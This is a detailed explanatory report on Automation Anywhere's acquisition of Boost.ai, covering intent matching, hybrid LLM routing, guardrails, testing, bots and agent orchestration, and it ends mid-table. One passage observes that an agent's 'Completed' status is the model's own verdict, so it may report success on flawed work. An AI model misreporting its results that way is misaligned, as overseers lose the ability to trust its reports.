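# Automation Anywhere's acquisition of Boost.ai

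## What did Automation Anywhere buy, and on what terms?

Automation Anywhere, a US company whose software carries out office work across business systems, announced on 24 November 2026 that it had completed its purchase of Boost.ai, a Norwegian maker of chat and voice AI for banks, insurers and other regulated organisations. The company did not disclose a price, according to Dina's report for the technology news site The Next Web, *Automation Anywhere completes Boost.ai deal to give its AI agents a voice* (2026). Automation Anywhere argues that customer service needs both software that converses with customers and software that works in the systems where a business keeps its records, and the purchase combines the two.

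Automation Anywhere, based in San Jose, California, built its business on robotic process automation (RPA), which uses software bots to repeat fixed steps in other programs, often through the screens that people use. A bot might open an emailed invoice, copy the amount into an accounting program and press "save", several thousand times a month. SiliconANGLE's *Automation Anywhere buys FortressIQ for its AI-powered process discovery platform* (2021) describes the buyer as one of the leading companies in the RPA market, with a platform that can learn the steps of a task and then generate a bot to perform them.

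The company has since changed its label twice. In November 2025 it bought Aisera, which makes self-service AI for IT, personnel and customer service departments. At the time, it called itself a provider of agentic process automation (APA), its name for a combination of AI agents, bots and human approvals (Automation Anywhere, 2025). In the Boost.ai release a year later, it used the phrase "agentic automation and orchestration" (Automation Anywhere, 2026). Orchestration means deciding which agent, bot, system or person does each step, in what order, and what happens if a step fails.

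Boost.ai is a company from Sandnes, in south-western Norway, founded in 2016. It sells a platform that lets a company's staff build chat and voice assistants without writing code. Its product page, *Build AI Agents that act, not just answer*, lists the banks Nordea, DNB and Metro Bank and the insurer Alm. Brand as customers. Nordic Capital, the private equity firm that invested in Boost.ai in 2021, says on its page *Boost.ai* that the company also serves public sector organisations in Europe and North America.

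### Answering a question and completing a request

Boost.ai makes conversational AI, software that converses with customers or employees in ordinary language by text or voice. Many such systems now use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can interpret and write language. An LLM on its own produces text. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses steps and uses tools to reach a goal, so it can look up or change records.

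An RPA bot follows steps that people set in advance, while an agent's model chooses its steps as it works, which helps with cases nobody scripted but makes the outcome harder to predict. The two companies use the word "agent" slightly differently. Boost.ai's "AI Agents" are the assistants that customers type or speak to, whereas Automation Anywhere mostly uses the word for software that works behind the conversation. A bank that compares the number of "agents" in the two product lines may therefore be counting different things.

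Two of the systems behind the conversation matter most for a bank. The core banking system holds the authoritative record of accounts, balances and cards. If a card is active there, it works, even if a chat message has told the customer otherwise. The customer relationship management (CRM) software stores customers' details and contact history, and call-centre employees usually have it open when a customer rings. A change in one system does not automatically reach the other unless somebody has connected them.

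When a customer who has moved house asks a bank's chat assistant how to change an address, the assistant can answer from the bank's help pages without accessing any records. It tells the customer to log in, open a form and attach proof of the new address. To complete the request, the software has to establish who the customer is, check whether the bank's rules require proof, write the new address to the core banking system and the CRM, confirm the change and log what it did. A mistake in completing the request could send a new bank card to a stranger, whereas a wrong answer wastes the customer's time.

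### The "Autonomy Gap"

Automation Anywhere calls the gap between answering a request and completing it the "Autonomy Gap". According to Dina, the company says today's AI agents can answer questions and complete simple tasks inside one application, but stall when a request involves more than one system, leaving a person to do the work. Settling an insurance claim or replacing a card, for example, involves checking identity, applying policy, updating several systems and keeping an audit trail (a record of who or what did each step, when, and on what authority).

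The proposed remedy is for Boost.ai's software to handle the conversation while Automation Anywhere's platform carries out the steps needed to fulfil the request. The company gives the example of a lost bank card. Mihir Shukla, Automation Anywhere's chief executive, said that Boost.ai gives the platform "a front door".

This is a reasonable description of office work, where a bank customer can change their address and still receive post at the old one. It is less convincing as a description of Boost.ai, which also sells software that completes requests. *Build AI Agents that act, not just answer* describes the company's ready-made integrations, which let its assistants execute transactions, update records and complete whole workflows. It also describes a connector for other systems that works with any application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program can send instructions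 to another.

That connector works only if the other system has an API. An older policy or account system may not have one for a given task, and there an RPA bot has an advantage because it can use the same screens as an employee. The most likely technical gain from the deal is therefore access to systems that Boost.ai's connectors cannot reach, along with better control of long processes that need several systems and a human approval. This is narrower than the claim in the announcement, which treats conversation and action as the two companies' separate specialities.

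The pairing of conversational AI with RPA predates the acquisition. *Boost.ai Partners with Lydonia, Heralding a New Age of Customer Service*, an earlier release about a partnership with the automation firm Lydonia Technologies, presented conversational AI as a multilingual interface for RPA, with a virtual agent that would talk to the customer or employee and collect the relevant information. A bank could already buy conversational software from Boost.ai and bots from another company. After the acquisition it can buy both from one supplier, which at least reduces disputes over whose product is at fault when a request fails between the two.

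### The buyer's figures

Automation Anywhere supports its argument with figures about both businesses. Dina published them at 13:16 GMT, sixteen minutes after the time stamp on the company's release, so that report is best read as an account of the company's claims rather than a test of them.

Automation Anywhere says Boost.ai's software can handle more than 36 languages and, in live use with customers, resolves over 90% of the requests it receives. The language figure does not show whether the software works as well in Thai, for example, as in Norwegian, or as well by telephone as in chat.

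The 90% figure is a resolution rate, the share of requests counted as settled without a human, and it depends on what the supplier counts. It is also hard to reconcile with the "Autonomy Gap". If Boost.ai's software already settles more than nine in ten of the requests it receives, at most a tenth can stall and need a person. The two claims are easier to reconcile if "resolved" includes conversations in which the customer received an answer and left, perhaps to fill in the form alone, or if customers phone about their harder requests instead of using the software. In either case, a bank cannot treat 90% as the share of card replacements or insurance claims that the combined product will complete.

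For its own platform, Automation Anywhere claims nearly half a billion "AI agent and automation executions a year" and more than 4,000 customers in over 90 countries. Spread evenly, that would be fewer than 125,000 executions per customer per year, or around 340 a day, a believable volume for large organisations that automate routine paperwork. But the total combines AI agents with conventional automations, so it does not show how many executions involved agents making choices and how many were bots copying fields between programs, as they did before LLMs arrived. An execution is a single run of the software and may cover only one small step of a customer's request. The figure also does not separate runs that succeeded from runs that an employee had to repair.

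If these numbers are accurate, Automation Anywhere has a large installed base to which it can offer Boost.ai's product. The numbers don't include how many customers already use both companies' software together, which would be the most relevant figure for assessing the argument for the deal.

The announcement also cites one outside assessment, by Gartner, a research firm that rates suppliers of business software. Gartner has named Boost.ai a leader among conversational AI platforms four years in a row. The rating has some value because Gartner compares Boost.ai with its competitors, but it reflects the company's standing in the market, not how many requests its software completes at any particular bank.

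### Dates, price and sellers

Boost.ai confirms the date of completion on its company page, *Confidence to automate. Control to shape. Power to scale*, and adds that its conversational and voice AI is "now part of the Automation Anywhere platform". An earlier notice on its website referred to Automation Anywhere "acquiring" the company, so the agreement was public before it closed. The date of the first announcement is unclear, so the time between announcement and completion is unknown. A long interval might have pointed to a wait for regulatory approval.

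The price and the form of payment are both unknown. Automation Anywhere may have paid in cash, in its own shares or partly in later instalments that depend on results. It also withheld the financial terms when it bought FortressIQ, an AI start-up, in December 2021, SiliconANGLE reported. There is no earlier valuation of Boost.ai to work from, because the company and Nordic Capital did not disclose the terms of the 2021 investment.

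Boost.ai appears to have been a fairly small company that was growing steadily. In *Nordic Capital and Boost.ai announce partnership to accelerate growth* (2021), the company put its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, at about 100 million Norwegian kroner at the end of 2020, or roughly €10 million at the exchange rate of the time. Nordic Capital later gave revenue of €15 million for 2023 and a staff of 135. The comparison is loose because the first figure measures subscriptions in force at one date and the second measures revenue over a year. These figures aren't enough to estimate the purchase price, because the 2023 figure was almost three years old when the deal closed and the multiple of revenue that Automation Anywhere was willing to pay is unknown.

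Boost.ai's earlier ownership suggests who the sellers were. When Nordic Capital invested in March 2021, the founders, the management team and existing owners, including the investment firms Finstart Nordic and Alliance Venture, stayed on as shareholders. Unless they sold their stakes before the 2026 deal, they were among the sellers. It is not clear how much each of them held by then, or whether the founders took shares in Automation Anywhere as part of their payment.

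The advisers on either side are also unknown, as is any regulator's role. Competition or foreign-investment law can require clearance before a purchase closes. Since this one has closed, the two companies presumably either obtained any clearance they needed beforehand or needed none.

There is little evidence of how the deal affected Boost.ai's staff and brand. After the completion notice appeared, *Meet our executive team* still listed ten Boost.ai executives, including Jerry Haywood, chief executive since November 2022, the founder Lars Ropeid Selsås, the co-founder Henry Vaage Iversen, and separate heads of finance, technology, sales and personnel. The company also kept selling its product under the Boost.ai name. This suggests that Boost.ai still ran as a separate unit when the deal closed. It is weak evidence about the following year, because buyers rarely merge finance and sales departments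 on the first day and company websites tend to be out of date.

It is still unclear whether existing customers, such as banks, can keep buying Boost.ai's conversational product alone, at what price and with how many years of support. It is also unclear how well the product will keep working with other suppliers' automation. Boost.ai has listed UiPath, one of Automation Anywhere's main rivals in RPA, among its technology partners. A bank that runs Boost.ai's assistants in front of UiPath's bots now relies on Automation Anywhere for the assistants, and Automation Anywhere has a commercial reason to replace the bots.

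## How does Boost.ai's software understand and answer a customer?

Boost.ai developed its software on the questions of one Norwegian bank, SpareBank 1 SR-Bank. According to Patria Private Equity Trust, which invested in Boost.ai, a partnership with the bank let founders Lars Ropeid Selsås, his brother Hadle Ropeid Selsås and Henry Vaage Iversen build the product with real data. The bank has since merged into SpareBank 1 Sør-Norge, which still appears among Boost.ai's customers. Real data mattered because customers rarely write the way a bank's help pages do; someone who needs to block a card may type only "lost wallet help".

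By January 2024, more than 500 organisations used the software, including nine of Norway's top ten banks and four of the top five Nordic insurers, according to Nordic Capital's *Spotlight on AI* (2024). The company had counted more than 60 million automated interactions since 2016. In September 2025 it claimed more than 150 million automated conversations. If both totals count the same thing, more than half of the traffic came in the twenty months between those dates. The company still quoted 150 million in March 2026, which suggests the figure was rounded for marketing.

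The same interview gives growth since Nordic Capital invested as "more than 100 per cent". The published figures suggest less, since revenue in 2023, measured in kroner, was about 70% above annual recurring revenue at the end of 2020. Both could be true, because a growing company's revenue for 2020 would have been lower than its annual recurring revenue at the end of that year. Norwegian companies file annual accounts with a public register, so the accounts for 2024 and 2025 should show how fast Boost.ai was growing when Automation Anywhere bought it.

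### From speech to text

Suppose a customer tells the bank's assistant "I've lost my wallet". The software can start on typed words at once, but on a phone call it first has to process the audio. *boost.ai Unveils Upgraded Voice Offering* (2025) describes two ways Boost.ai offers to do this.

Enterprise Voice converts the speech to text, processes the text much as it would a chat message, and converts the reply back to speech. It can mask personal data such as names or account numbers. The first conversion is its weak point, because if the software transcribes "block my card" as "book my car", every later step works on the wrong sentence. To reduce such errors, a bank can add its own product names and acronyms to the recogniser's vocabulary, and compare recognition engines on real recordings before choosing one.

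Express Voice skips the transcript and sends the audio directly to a multimodal model, an AI model that accepts sound as well as text. This removes a delay. Boost.ai recommends Express Voice for opening a conversation and answering simple questions. The company lists masking and its main controls only under Enterprise Voice.

Adaptive Voice, launched in March 2026, switches between the two within one call. According to TechIntelPro's *Boost.ai Launches Adaptive Voice for Flexible, Compliant AI Conversations* (2026), which closely follows the company's release, the software switches when a request becomes complex or regulated. The article does not explain how the software recognises that point. A caller who asks about opening hours may then read out an account number before the software has switched, so a bank would want to test that case.

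### Matching the words to an intent

An intent is a predefined category for what a customer wants, such as "report a lost card". Natural language understanding (NLU) is the part of a conversational system that matches a customer's words to an intent. Boost.ai's NLU first identifies the language, corrects spelling, reduces words to their stems (so "blocked" and "blocking" both become "block") and picks out details such as names and dates.

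Several neural networks then process the message. Some process the words in order and retain information from earlier ones, while others detect short patterns of neighbouring words. *How does Natural Language Understanding (NLU) work?*, a Boost.ai article updated in March 2026, explains why counting keywords is not enough. A traveller who cancelled a trip and one whose airline cancelled it use nearly the same words to ask for a refund. Older software that discards "I" and "you" as filler cannot distinguish the two requests, although the travellers may be owed different amounts.

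The networks produce a score for each intent. In an example from another company article, *Deep learning conversational AI*, a plain question about car insurance scores 99.42% for the intent "Order car insurance". This score is not the chance that the reply will be right, because in a standard classifier the scores for all the intents add up to 100% even when the question fits none of them. Some intent still gets the highest score, and if the software acts on it, the customer gets a reply to a question they did not ask, which is known as a false positive.

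The usual protection is a confidence threshold, the lowest score at which the software will act. Cognigy's *Thresholds*, the documentation of a rival product, describes score boundaries that determine whether the system accepts an intent, asks the customer to confirm it, or rejects it. Boost.ai's software also has three responses: the normal answer, a hedged answer that states which part of the question the software recognised and offers a link, or no answer.

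Before the software classifies a message, an additional network shortens it to its key phrases, and the software scores those phrases alongside the original. Boost.ai calls this Automatic Semantic Understanding. A customer might write, "Hi, I was on the bus this morning and now I can't find my wallet, my mum said to contact you." The message is much easier to classify when it is shortened to "can't find wallet".

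The company tested the feature on a few thousand randomly chosen customer questions and graded the replies from 1 to 5. Bad replies fell from 18.3% to 4.5% with the feature switched on, and the worst false positives fell by 92%. This is evidence that the feature helps, though the company did not identify the graders. The test only compared Boost.ai's software with and without the feature, so it doesn't show whether the product is better than a competitor's.

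### Hybrid NLU: the LLM as second choice

In 2023 Boost.ai added LLMs to this system with version 12 of its platform. In the press release, reprinted by MarTech Series as *Boost.ai Unveils Large Language Model Enhancements to Conversational AI Platform*, Haywood argued that banks could not risk giving customers direct access to generative AI. To address this risk, the company used a design called Hybrid NLU.

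*A hybrid LLM chat experience*, a Boost.ai blog post last updated in November 2023, describes how the software handles a message. The intent engine first checks the message against its intents, and if it finds a suitable one, the message never reaches an LLM. Otherwise, an LLM tries to choose an intent, which it can do without sample sentences from the bank because its training covered language in general. In the post's example of the lost wallet, the LLM can connect the message to "block card" even though nobody has trained the assistant on wallets. If a question fits no intent, the software can search the bank's website and documents and pass what it finds to an LLM, which writes an answer.

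When the LLM only chooses an intent, it may start the wrong script, but the bank has approved every word the customer reads. The wording can also be wrong if the LLM writes the answer itself.

The table shows how the system might handle four messages if the threshold were 80%. The scores, threshold and outcomes are invented.

| Customer's message | Highest-scoring intent | Invented score | What happens next |
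|---|---|---|---|
| "Please block my card" | Block card | 97% | The card-blocking script starts, with no LLM involved |
| "I've lost my wallet" | Lost property in a branch | 38% | The LLM chooses "Block card", and the same script starts |
| "Does my card insure a phone I bought with it?" | Order a card | 31% | The LLM finds no suitable intent, so it writes an answer from the card's insurance terms |
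| "How long is my travel insurance valid?" | Buy travel insurance | 86% | The customer gets a sales page, which is the wrong reply |

The travel insurance question goes wrong because the intent engine's high score keeps the message from reaching the LLM, which might well have detected that the customer already has a policy. Hybrid NLU therefore depends on the intent engine giving low scores to questions it cannot handle. Boost.ai says it accepts slightly lower accuracy from the engine to reduce false positives, which also leaves more messages for the LLM.

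Choosing the threshold is as much a business decision as a technical one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank receives 1,000 messages. At a threshold of 80%, the intent engine answers 800 of them, 16 wrongly. At 60%, it answers 900, 46 wrongly. The lower threshold avoids 100 LLM calls but adds 30 wrong replies. That may be acceptable for questions about opening hours, but not if the reply starts a script that blocks a card.

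Boost.ai supports the design with a test on data from a large bank that was already its customer. The intent engine identified the right intent about 94% of the time, and the LLM about 79%. The comparison favours the engine because it learns from sample sentences, while the company says the LLM's main attraction is that it doesn't need them. The test also dates from 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, and LLMs have improved a great deal since. In its press release for version 12, Boost.ai put LLM accuracy at 85%, so the company's figures for that year varied.

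The blog post adds that the combination can beat either model alone, but gives no number. The gain may be small. Suppose the engine is right on 99% of the 80% of messages with the highest scores and on 74% of the rest, which gives the overall 94%. If the LLM handles the other 20% and gets 79% of them right, the total rises to 95%. There may be no gain if those messages are also hard for the LLM. A bank could measure the gain by running both models on its own low-scoring messages.

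Boost.ai also tried embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how close two texts are in meaning. The top match was the right intent only 57% of the time, or 62% with all the training data. The right intent was among the top 50 matches in 93% of cases, or 98% with all the training data. An LLM can then choose from a shortlist of 50 intents instead of more than a thousand, which makes each call cheaper. However, the LLM cannot choose the right intent for the remaining 2% to 7% of messages, because it is not on the shortlist.

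### Compared with an assistant built only on an LLM

A bank could instead give every message to an LLM, along with the bank's help pages and instructions on how to behave. This has become a more serious option since 2023. The two designs differ most in what the bank has to maintain.

A typical bank on Boost.ai's platform has 1,200 to 1,300 intents, and a public sector body about 6,000, according to Nordic Capital. Each intent needs sample sentences and a reply. At a hypothetical 20 sentences per intent, 1,250 intents would need 25,000 sentences. Somebody also has to make sure that intents such as "card not working" and "problems ordering card" do not overlap. Boost.ai requires everyone on the customer's project team to take a certification course that includes building intents and cleaning training data, according to its entry in a UK government marketplace, *Conversational AI powered Virtual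 Agents (intelligent chatbots), Voice and IVR*. Version 12 reduced some of this work by using an LLM to suggest replies and generate training sentences.

An LLM-only assistant needs no sample sentences and handles unexpected phrasing better, but the bank has to maintain the documents it draws on. If a help page gives last year's fee, the assistant will probably quote it, and an unclear page that a patient person could work out may lead to a wrong answer that sounds confident. The bank also has to retest the assistant after every change of model.

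*A hybrid LLM chat experience* gives a simple cost calculation. If the intent engine handles 80% of messages, the bank pays for LLM calls only on the other 20%, so its LLM spending falls by 80%. This leaves out the wages of the people who maintain the intents. LLM prices have also dropped sharply since the post appeared, which reduces the saving on each message but not the wages. Intents may still be cheaper for a bank with heavy traffic in a few common questions, but probably not for one with many rare questions.

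Predictability is the strongest remaining argument for intents. Once the software has chosen "block card", the customer gets the script that the bank's lawyers approved, in the same words every time. The script is correct only if the software has matched the question properly, so intents alone don't guarantee the "correct and consistent responses every time" promised in the marketplace entry. An LLM-only assistant can become more predictable by calling fixed scripts for sensitive tasks. Boost.ai has moved towards the same arrangement by letting LLMs conduct more of the conversation while keeping scripts for the most important parts.

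Boost.ai claims resolution rates above 90% in its marketplace entry, but in *Why boost.ai?* it backs only a minimum of 40% automation with a money-back guarantee.

### Writing and checking a reply

In April 2024, Boost.ai announced Generative Action, a feature that moved its software towards LLM-led conversations. A bank can let an LLM write replies on some topics and keep predefined text on others. It can also restrict the LLM to approved sources, such as particular web pages or documents, and set guardrails, which are checks that limit what an AI system may accept, say or do. Some guardrails apply everywhere and others to a single topic, so a bank might allow a relaxed tone about opening hours and forbid investment recommendations. Later that year, Boost.ai combined the management of guardrails and knowledge sources, which lets a bank correct a rule or a document centrally.

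*boost.ai Introduces Generative Action, Enterprise-Ready GenAI for Customer Service* (2024) also describes two kinds of link to other software. An "API hook" fetches information, such as a delivery date, from another system for use in the conversation. An "action hook" starts a predefined flow when the conversation reaches a sensitive action. With the lost wallet, an LLM could help the customer work out what was in it and which cards are a concern. If the customer then asked to block a card, the action hook would start a fixed sequence that confirms the card, checks the customer's identity and sends the instruction to the bank's systems.

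This division is sensible because the LLM doesn't decide how an account is changed. The company's products still carry risk, although Haywood called them "risk-free" in the release. The LLM can misread which action the customer wants, or give bad advice before any fixed sequence begins.

By November 2026, a model called Presis made many of the quick decisions in a conversation. Boost.ai fine-tunes and hosts Presis, while the customer still chooses the model that writes the replies. *Build AI Agents that act, not just answer* lists three tasks for Presis: sending a message to the right agent, detecting questions outside the assistant's scope, and checking that answers are grounded, meaning supported by the source material. If a bank's help page says a new card will arrive within five working days and the LLM writes "tomorrow", the grounding check should catch the error. But if cards now take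 eight days and nobody has updated the page, an answer of five days will pass because it matches the source.

The company advertises Presis as up to 2.5 times faster than the models it replaces. Speed is especially useful on the telephone, where a two-second pause feels like a dropped call. But the claim includes neither the names of the older models nor an error rate, and the share of bad answers a guardrail misses matters more than how quickly it checks them.

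When the software cannot help, it can pass the conversation to an employee with the earlier messages attached, taking account of queues, priorities and opening hours. How useful this is depends on how well the bank has connected its call-centre software. The bank can also use these conversations to find where the assistant needs work. destinationCRM's *boost.ai Launches AI Powered CX Insights* describes a tool that sorts conversations by outcome and shows why the software automated some and escalated others. If fifty customers in a week reach an employee after asking how long their travel insurance lasts, the bank probably needs an intent for that question.

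### Several agents instead of one

Boost.ai now encourages its clients to divide the work among several agents, such as one for billing, one for authentication and one for claims. Its explainer *Multi-Agent AI* describes an "Agent Orchestrator" that reads each request and chooses an agent from short descriptions of what each one covers. The orchestrator asks a follow-up question if the request is unclear, takes the conversation back if the customer changes the subject, and answers general questions that no agent covers. Each agent needs access only to the systems for its own work, which limits the damage from a mistake, since a billing agent with no connection to the claims system, for example, cannot alter a claim.

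The software routes each request using fixed rules, the conversation history and an LLM's interpretation of the request. Fixed rules handle processes that must always follow the same path. For instance, a bank could set a rule that sends every fraud report to a particular agent, regardless of how the LLM interprets it.

In 2023, Boost.ai argued that trained intents should be tried first because they were more accurate than an LLM. It now presents routing by description as a way to escape "rigid, intent-based logic" and the training data it requires. The software can generate the descriptions automatically. Intents still exist, and a bank can still use predefined answers for individual topics, but the company no longer describes the LLM as a fallback for when the intent engine fails. Routing by description is somewhat less predictable, because staff can add a sentence to a trained intent and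 see the score change, whereas after editing a description they have to test whether the model now sends customers to the right place.

### Tests with simulated customers, and version 14

An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so a list of expected questions and answers became a weaker test as LLMs handled more of the conversation. Boost.ai introduced Test Studio in April 2025 to address this. According to *Test Studio by boost.ai* (2025), the tool uses generative AI to simulate different types of customer and tracks the assistant's accuracy over repeated tests. One simulated customer might be confused and polite, while another tries to make the assistant depart from its script.

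The tests run on a copy of the bank's staging environment, the version it uses for trials. According to *Validate AI Agent performance with built-in testing and tools*, staff state what a good answer must include, and the software marks each run pass or fail. It can also place large numbers of test calls and show where pauses build up. Once an assistant is live, a bank can split real traffic between two versions of a conversation and compare the results.

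Alex Philbrook, who runs the platform at the software company Sage, said in Boost.ai's announcement that the tool helps build confidence among Sage's leadership. His testimonial doesn't include failure rates from before or after Sage started using the tool.

Even if an assistant passes 200 simulated conversations out of 200, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule for a test with no failures. At 10,000 conversations a month, that would mean up to about 150 failures. The estimate also assumes that the simulated customers resemble real ones. A model asked to play an angry customer may still write in complete sentences, and may never produce a message that mentions the bus, the wallet and the mother together. Old transcripts from the bank's own customers, with personal details removed, would make a useful second test.

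Boost.ai announced version 14 of its platform on 21 October 2026, about a month before the sale closed. *boost.ai Puts AI Agent Control Back in the Hands of CX Teams* (2026) lists three main additions: tests that compare LLMs, AI help with building integrations, and a fully configurable chat panel ("CX" means customer experience). The first two change how a bank runs the system, while the chat panel mostly affects what customers see.

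The model tests let staff run the same task or guardrail on several LLMs and compare quality, speed and cost. A bank might find that a cheap model answers questions about branch hours well enough, and keep an expensive one for mortgage terms. The tests also make it easier to replace a model when a better one appears, though the comparison depends on how well the bank defines a correct answer.

The help with integrations matters more for the acquisition. Boost.ai's product page describes an assistant that helps staff build a connection to another system from a plain-language request, without waiting for developers. Someone who knows the bank's systems still has to check that the new connection changes the right field on the right customer's account.

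## How does Automation Anywhere's platform carry out work across systems?

Automation Anywhere started with the systems that hold customers' records, whereas Boost.ai started with what customers say and added links to those systems later. Sacra's *Automation Anywhere* dates the company to 2003. IBM, which once sold a version of Automation Anywhere's RPA software, gives order processing as an example. The software records the steps a person takes to process an order, and a bot repeats them.

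### From recorded steps to AI agents

A bot copies a process, so a company first has to know how its employees actually work, which may differ a good deal from the manual. FortressIQ, a San Francisco company, made software for finding and mapping these processes. Automation Anywhere announced on 23 December 2021 that it had agreed to buy FortressIQ, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised on the deal. The purchase was meant to help customers choose which processes to automate, but it did little for cases that nobody could script in advance.

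The company turned to those cases in June 2024 with AI Agent Studio, a tool that lets customers choose an AI model, connect it to their own data and give it prepared instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Automation Anywhere levels up business process automation with generative AI* (2024) gives the example of an agent that finds a substitute when a product is out of stock. TechTarget reported that the company had been using the name APA for about a year by the time of its 2025 user conference. At the conference, the company introduced the Process Reasoning Engine (PRE), the AI part of the platform, which Automation Anywhere (2025) called a significant step towards "artificial general intelligence for work". The product documentation describes a much more ordinary set of AI features inside a system of scripts, rules and approvals.

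TechIntelPro's *Automation Anywhere Q3* (2025) mentions version .38 of the platform among the company's news that December. That version added agents that work towards a goal instead of following a script. It also added the Mozart Orchestrator, which was partly a renaming of an existing product. Automation Anywhere's *From Custom Scripts to Native Connectors*, a page of product updates from several years, gives its earlier name as Process Composer.

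### What happens when a bot runs

An insurer might receive address changes through a web form and have to enter each one in a policy system from the 1990s. A bot does this as an employee would, by opening the form, logging in to the policy system, finding the customer, typing the new address and saving it.

The work starts with a trigger, which can be a schedule, an employee's click or an event in another program, such as the arrival of a form. Event triggers are fairly recent on this platform. Before them, developers could have a bot check for new forms every 15 minutes, for example, but runs were wasted when no forms had arrived, and new forms had to wait for the next check.

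The Control Room, the central application for managing bots, then sends the bot to a Bot Runner, the computer where it will run. The Control Room also holds the schedules, controls which employees may start or stop a bot, and keeps the logs, according to Automation Anywhere's *Control Room overview*.

The bot needs a username and password to log in to the policy system. The platform keeps these in a Credential Vault rather than in the script, where anyone who could open the script could read them. The vault groups credentials in "lockers" that only certain users can open. According to Automation Anywhere's *Credentials and lockers in the Credential Vault*, the sensitive values stay out of the bot and the device it runs on. The insurer could keep the policy system's password in a locker for the address team, so that the marketing department's bots could not use it.

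Once logged in, the bot works through its steps, but an event such as a pop-up about planned maintenance or a prompt to log in again may interrupt it. A developer can prepare for this with a feature called Interrupt Handler, which follows a recovery rule and then resumes the script where it stopped. The company claims that this makes processes "up to 80% more resilient" but doesn't explain how it measured resilience.

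Finally, the Control Room logs what happened. A log entry can show that the bot typed an address and pressed "save" even if the policy system rejected the address because the postcode was too long. A careful developer therefore adds a last step in which the bot reopens the record and compares the address with the form.

If the policy system had an API, the insurer could use what Automation Anywhere calls an API task instead of a screen-based bot. The company says API tasks respond faster than bots in the same process. They also keep working when someone redesigns the screen.

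### Why a changed screen stops a bot

With a screen-based bot, the insurer doesn't have to replace its old system or pay anyone to build an API for it. Other suppliers sell screen-driven software for the same reason. ServiceNow's *Creating AI agents for AI Desktop Actions* lists working with legacy systems and web applications without APIs among the uses of its product.

The same design can fail when a page changes. An employee will still find a "Save" button that has moved to the other side of the page, but a bot looks for it by the properties it recorded, such as the label and the position in the page's code, and may not find it. Microsoft, which sells a competing tool, says an automation typically stops when it cannot find an element on the screen. Stopping is inconvenient, but it is better than entering data in the wrong field.

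Automation Anywhere's remedy is a feature called Generative Recorder, which tries to find the missing element in up to three ways. Automation Anywhere's *Generative Recorder FAQs* gives the order:

1. A conventional algorithm searches with extra details that the software saved when the developer built the bot.
2. If that fails, an AI model that can interpret images looks for the element on the screen.
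3. If that fails too, an LLM searches the page's code.

The software then checks the result. If the bot is about to enter text, for example, the element must be a text box. When the image model's confidence is too low, the software tries again, and if it still cannot identify the element, the bot stops with an error message. The audit log records each successful repair, with the name of the automation and the line where the problem arose. A developer must accept the change before it becomes permanent.

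These precautions are sensible, but the company overstates how well they work. Its FAQ claims that its prompts prevent hallucinations (false output from an AI model) "altogether", while its main page on the feature warns that generative models can produce errors and advises customers to check the results.

The feature also works only on web pages in Chrome and Edge. It would not work on the insurer's policy system if that system is a desktop program, and old desktop programs are a common reason for choosing bots. This limit may matter less than it appears, because a program from the 1990s probably changes its screens less often than a website does. For existing bots, a developer has to record the screen elements again before the repair feature can use the extra details.

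### What an AI agent adds

A bot for address changes can follow one script because every form has the same fields. Claims for stolen property vary more. One customer may attach a receipt but no police report, and another may give the number of a policy that expired last month. Writing a rule for each combination soon produces a long list that somebody has to maintain.

Automation Anywhere uses such a claim to show how a developer sets up an agent. The developer writes a short instruction to retrieve the policy and police report details and to ask a human if anything is missing. An LLM expands this into a role, a goal and a plan. The developer then gives the agent existing automations that it can call as tools. One looks up the claim, another fetches the police report, a third gets the policy, and a fourth tracks which details have arrived. The agent receives a claim number and must return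 a complete set of details.

The LLM chooses which tool to call next and what information to pass to it. If the claim record contains no police report number, the LLM can prompt an employee for it instead of calling the police report tool with an empty field. According to Automation Anywhere, the tools can be ordinary bots, API tasks, whole processes, forms or other agents. So an agent often works through the same scripted bots that the company sold before, and it cannot use a bot that has broken because a screen changed.

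The LLM also decides when the job is finished. An agent ends its run as "Completed", "Failed" or, if the developer allows it, "Cancelled". The default instruction is to choose "Completed" if the model achieved its goal, so the status is the model's own assessment of its work. If it treats an expired policy as current, it may still report success. An insurer that wants a stricter check can add a rule after the agent's step, such as one that compares the policy's expiry date with the date of the theft.

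The documentation's list of supported models includes GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three versions of Claude 4.5, all released in 2024 or 2025. Newer models are considerably more capable, so a customer should ask which of these an agent can use now.

### The orchestrator, the reasoning engine and the connectors

Once the insurer has the details of a claim, someone must still decide whether the policy covers the theft, approve the amount, pay the customer and update the records. The Mozart Orchestrator coordinates these steps. Developers use it to draw the process as a diagram of bots, API tasks, agents, forms and approvals, joined by if/else rules. It then runs the process, and can pause it for days while waiting for a person. Automation Anywhere says it can also run several branches at once, so the insurer could request the police report and check the policy at the same time.

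Sources describe the PRE's role differently. According to Automation Anywhere's *Mozart Orchestrator-FAQs*, the PRE determines what needs to happen and why, and the orchestrator determines the order and timing. When a developer imports a process diagram, the PRE interprets it and applies the organisation's policies, and the orchestrator turns the result into a detailed plan. The PRE then guides the choices of individual agents while the plan runs. Channel Post MEA's *Automation Anywhere Unveils AI‑Native Agentic Enterprise Solutions with OpenAI* says that OpenAI's models do the reasoning and the PRE handles the "governed execution", which in the FAQ is mostly the orchestrator's job.

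Both accounts make more sense if the PRE is a collective name. Automation Anywhere describes it as a framework of AI models, algorithms and private information about each customer, built into several products. It covers reading documents and repairing bots as well as guiding agents. A customer who is told that a process "uses the PRE" therefore learns little, and would do better to ask which model handles each step and what it is allowed to decide.

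The company has also said that the PRE learns continuously from more than 400 million executions, but it is unclear what it learns from them. The Generative Recorder FAQ rules out training that feature's models on customers' business data, so the PRE may learn from technical records, such as which buttons moved and which repairs worked.

Connectors are ready-made links to other programs' APIs. They handle the login and offer common actions, so developers don't have to write that code. Version .41 added twelve, including Slack for messages, Okta for employee accounts and Snowflake for stored data. None of the twelve is for a core banking or insurance policy system. Automation Anywhere also lists connectors for Salesforce, best known for its CRM, and for business software from SAP, ServiceNow and Workday, as well as a tool for generating new connectors. A bank can therefore expect to connect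 its CRM quickly, but it may have to build the link to its core banking system or use a bot.

### Which decisions does a model make?

The release notes for version .38 distinguish between workflows in which people define every step and workflows in which an agent decides the steps. Most real processes would probably mix the two. The table shows how the documentation divides the decisions.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
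|---|---|
| When a process starts | A person, a schedule or a trigger with conditions that staff have set |
| Which step of the process comes next | The process diagram and its if/else rules |
| Which tool an agent calls next | The LLM |
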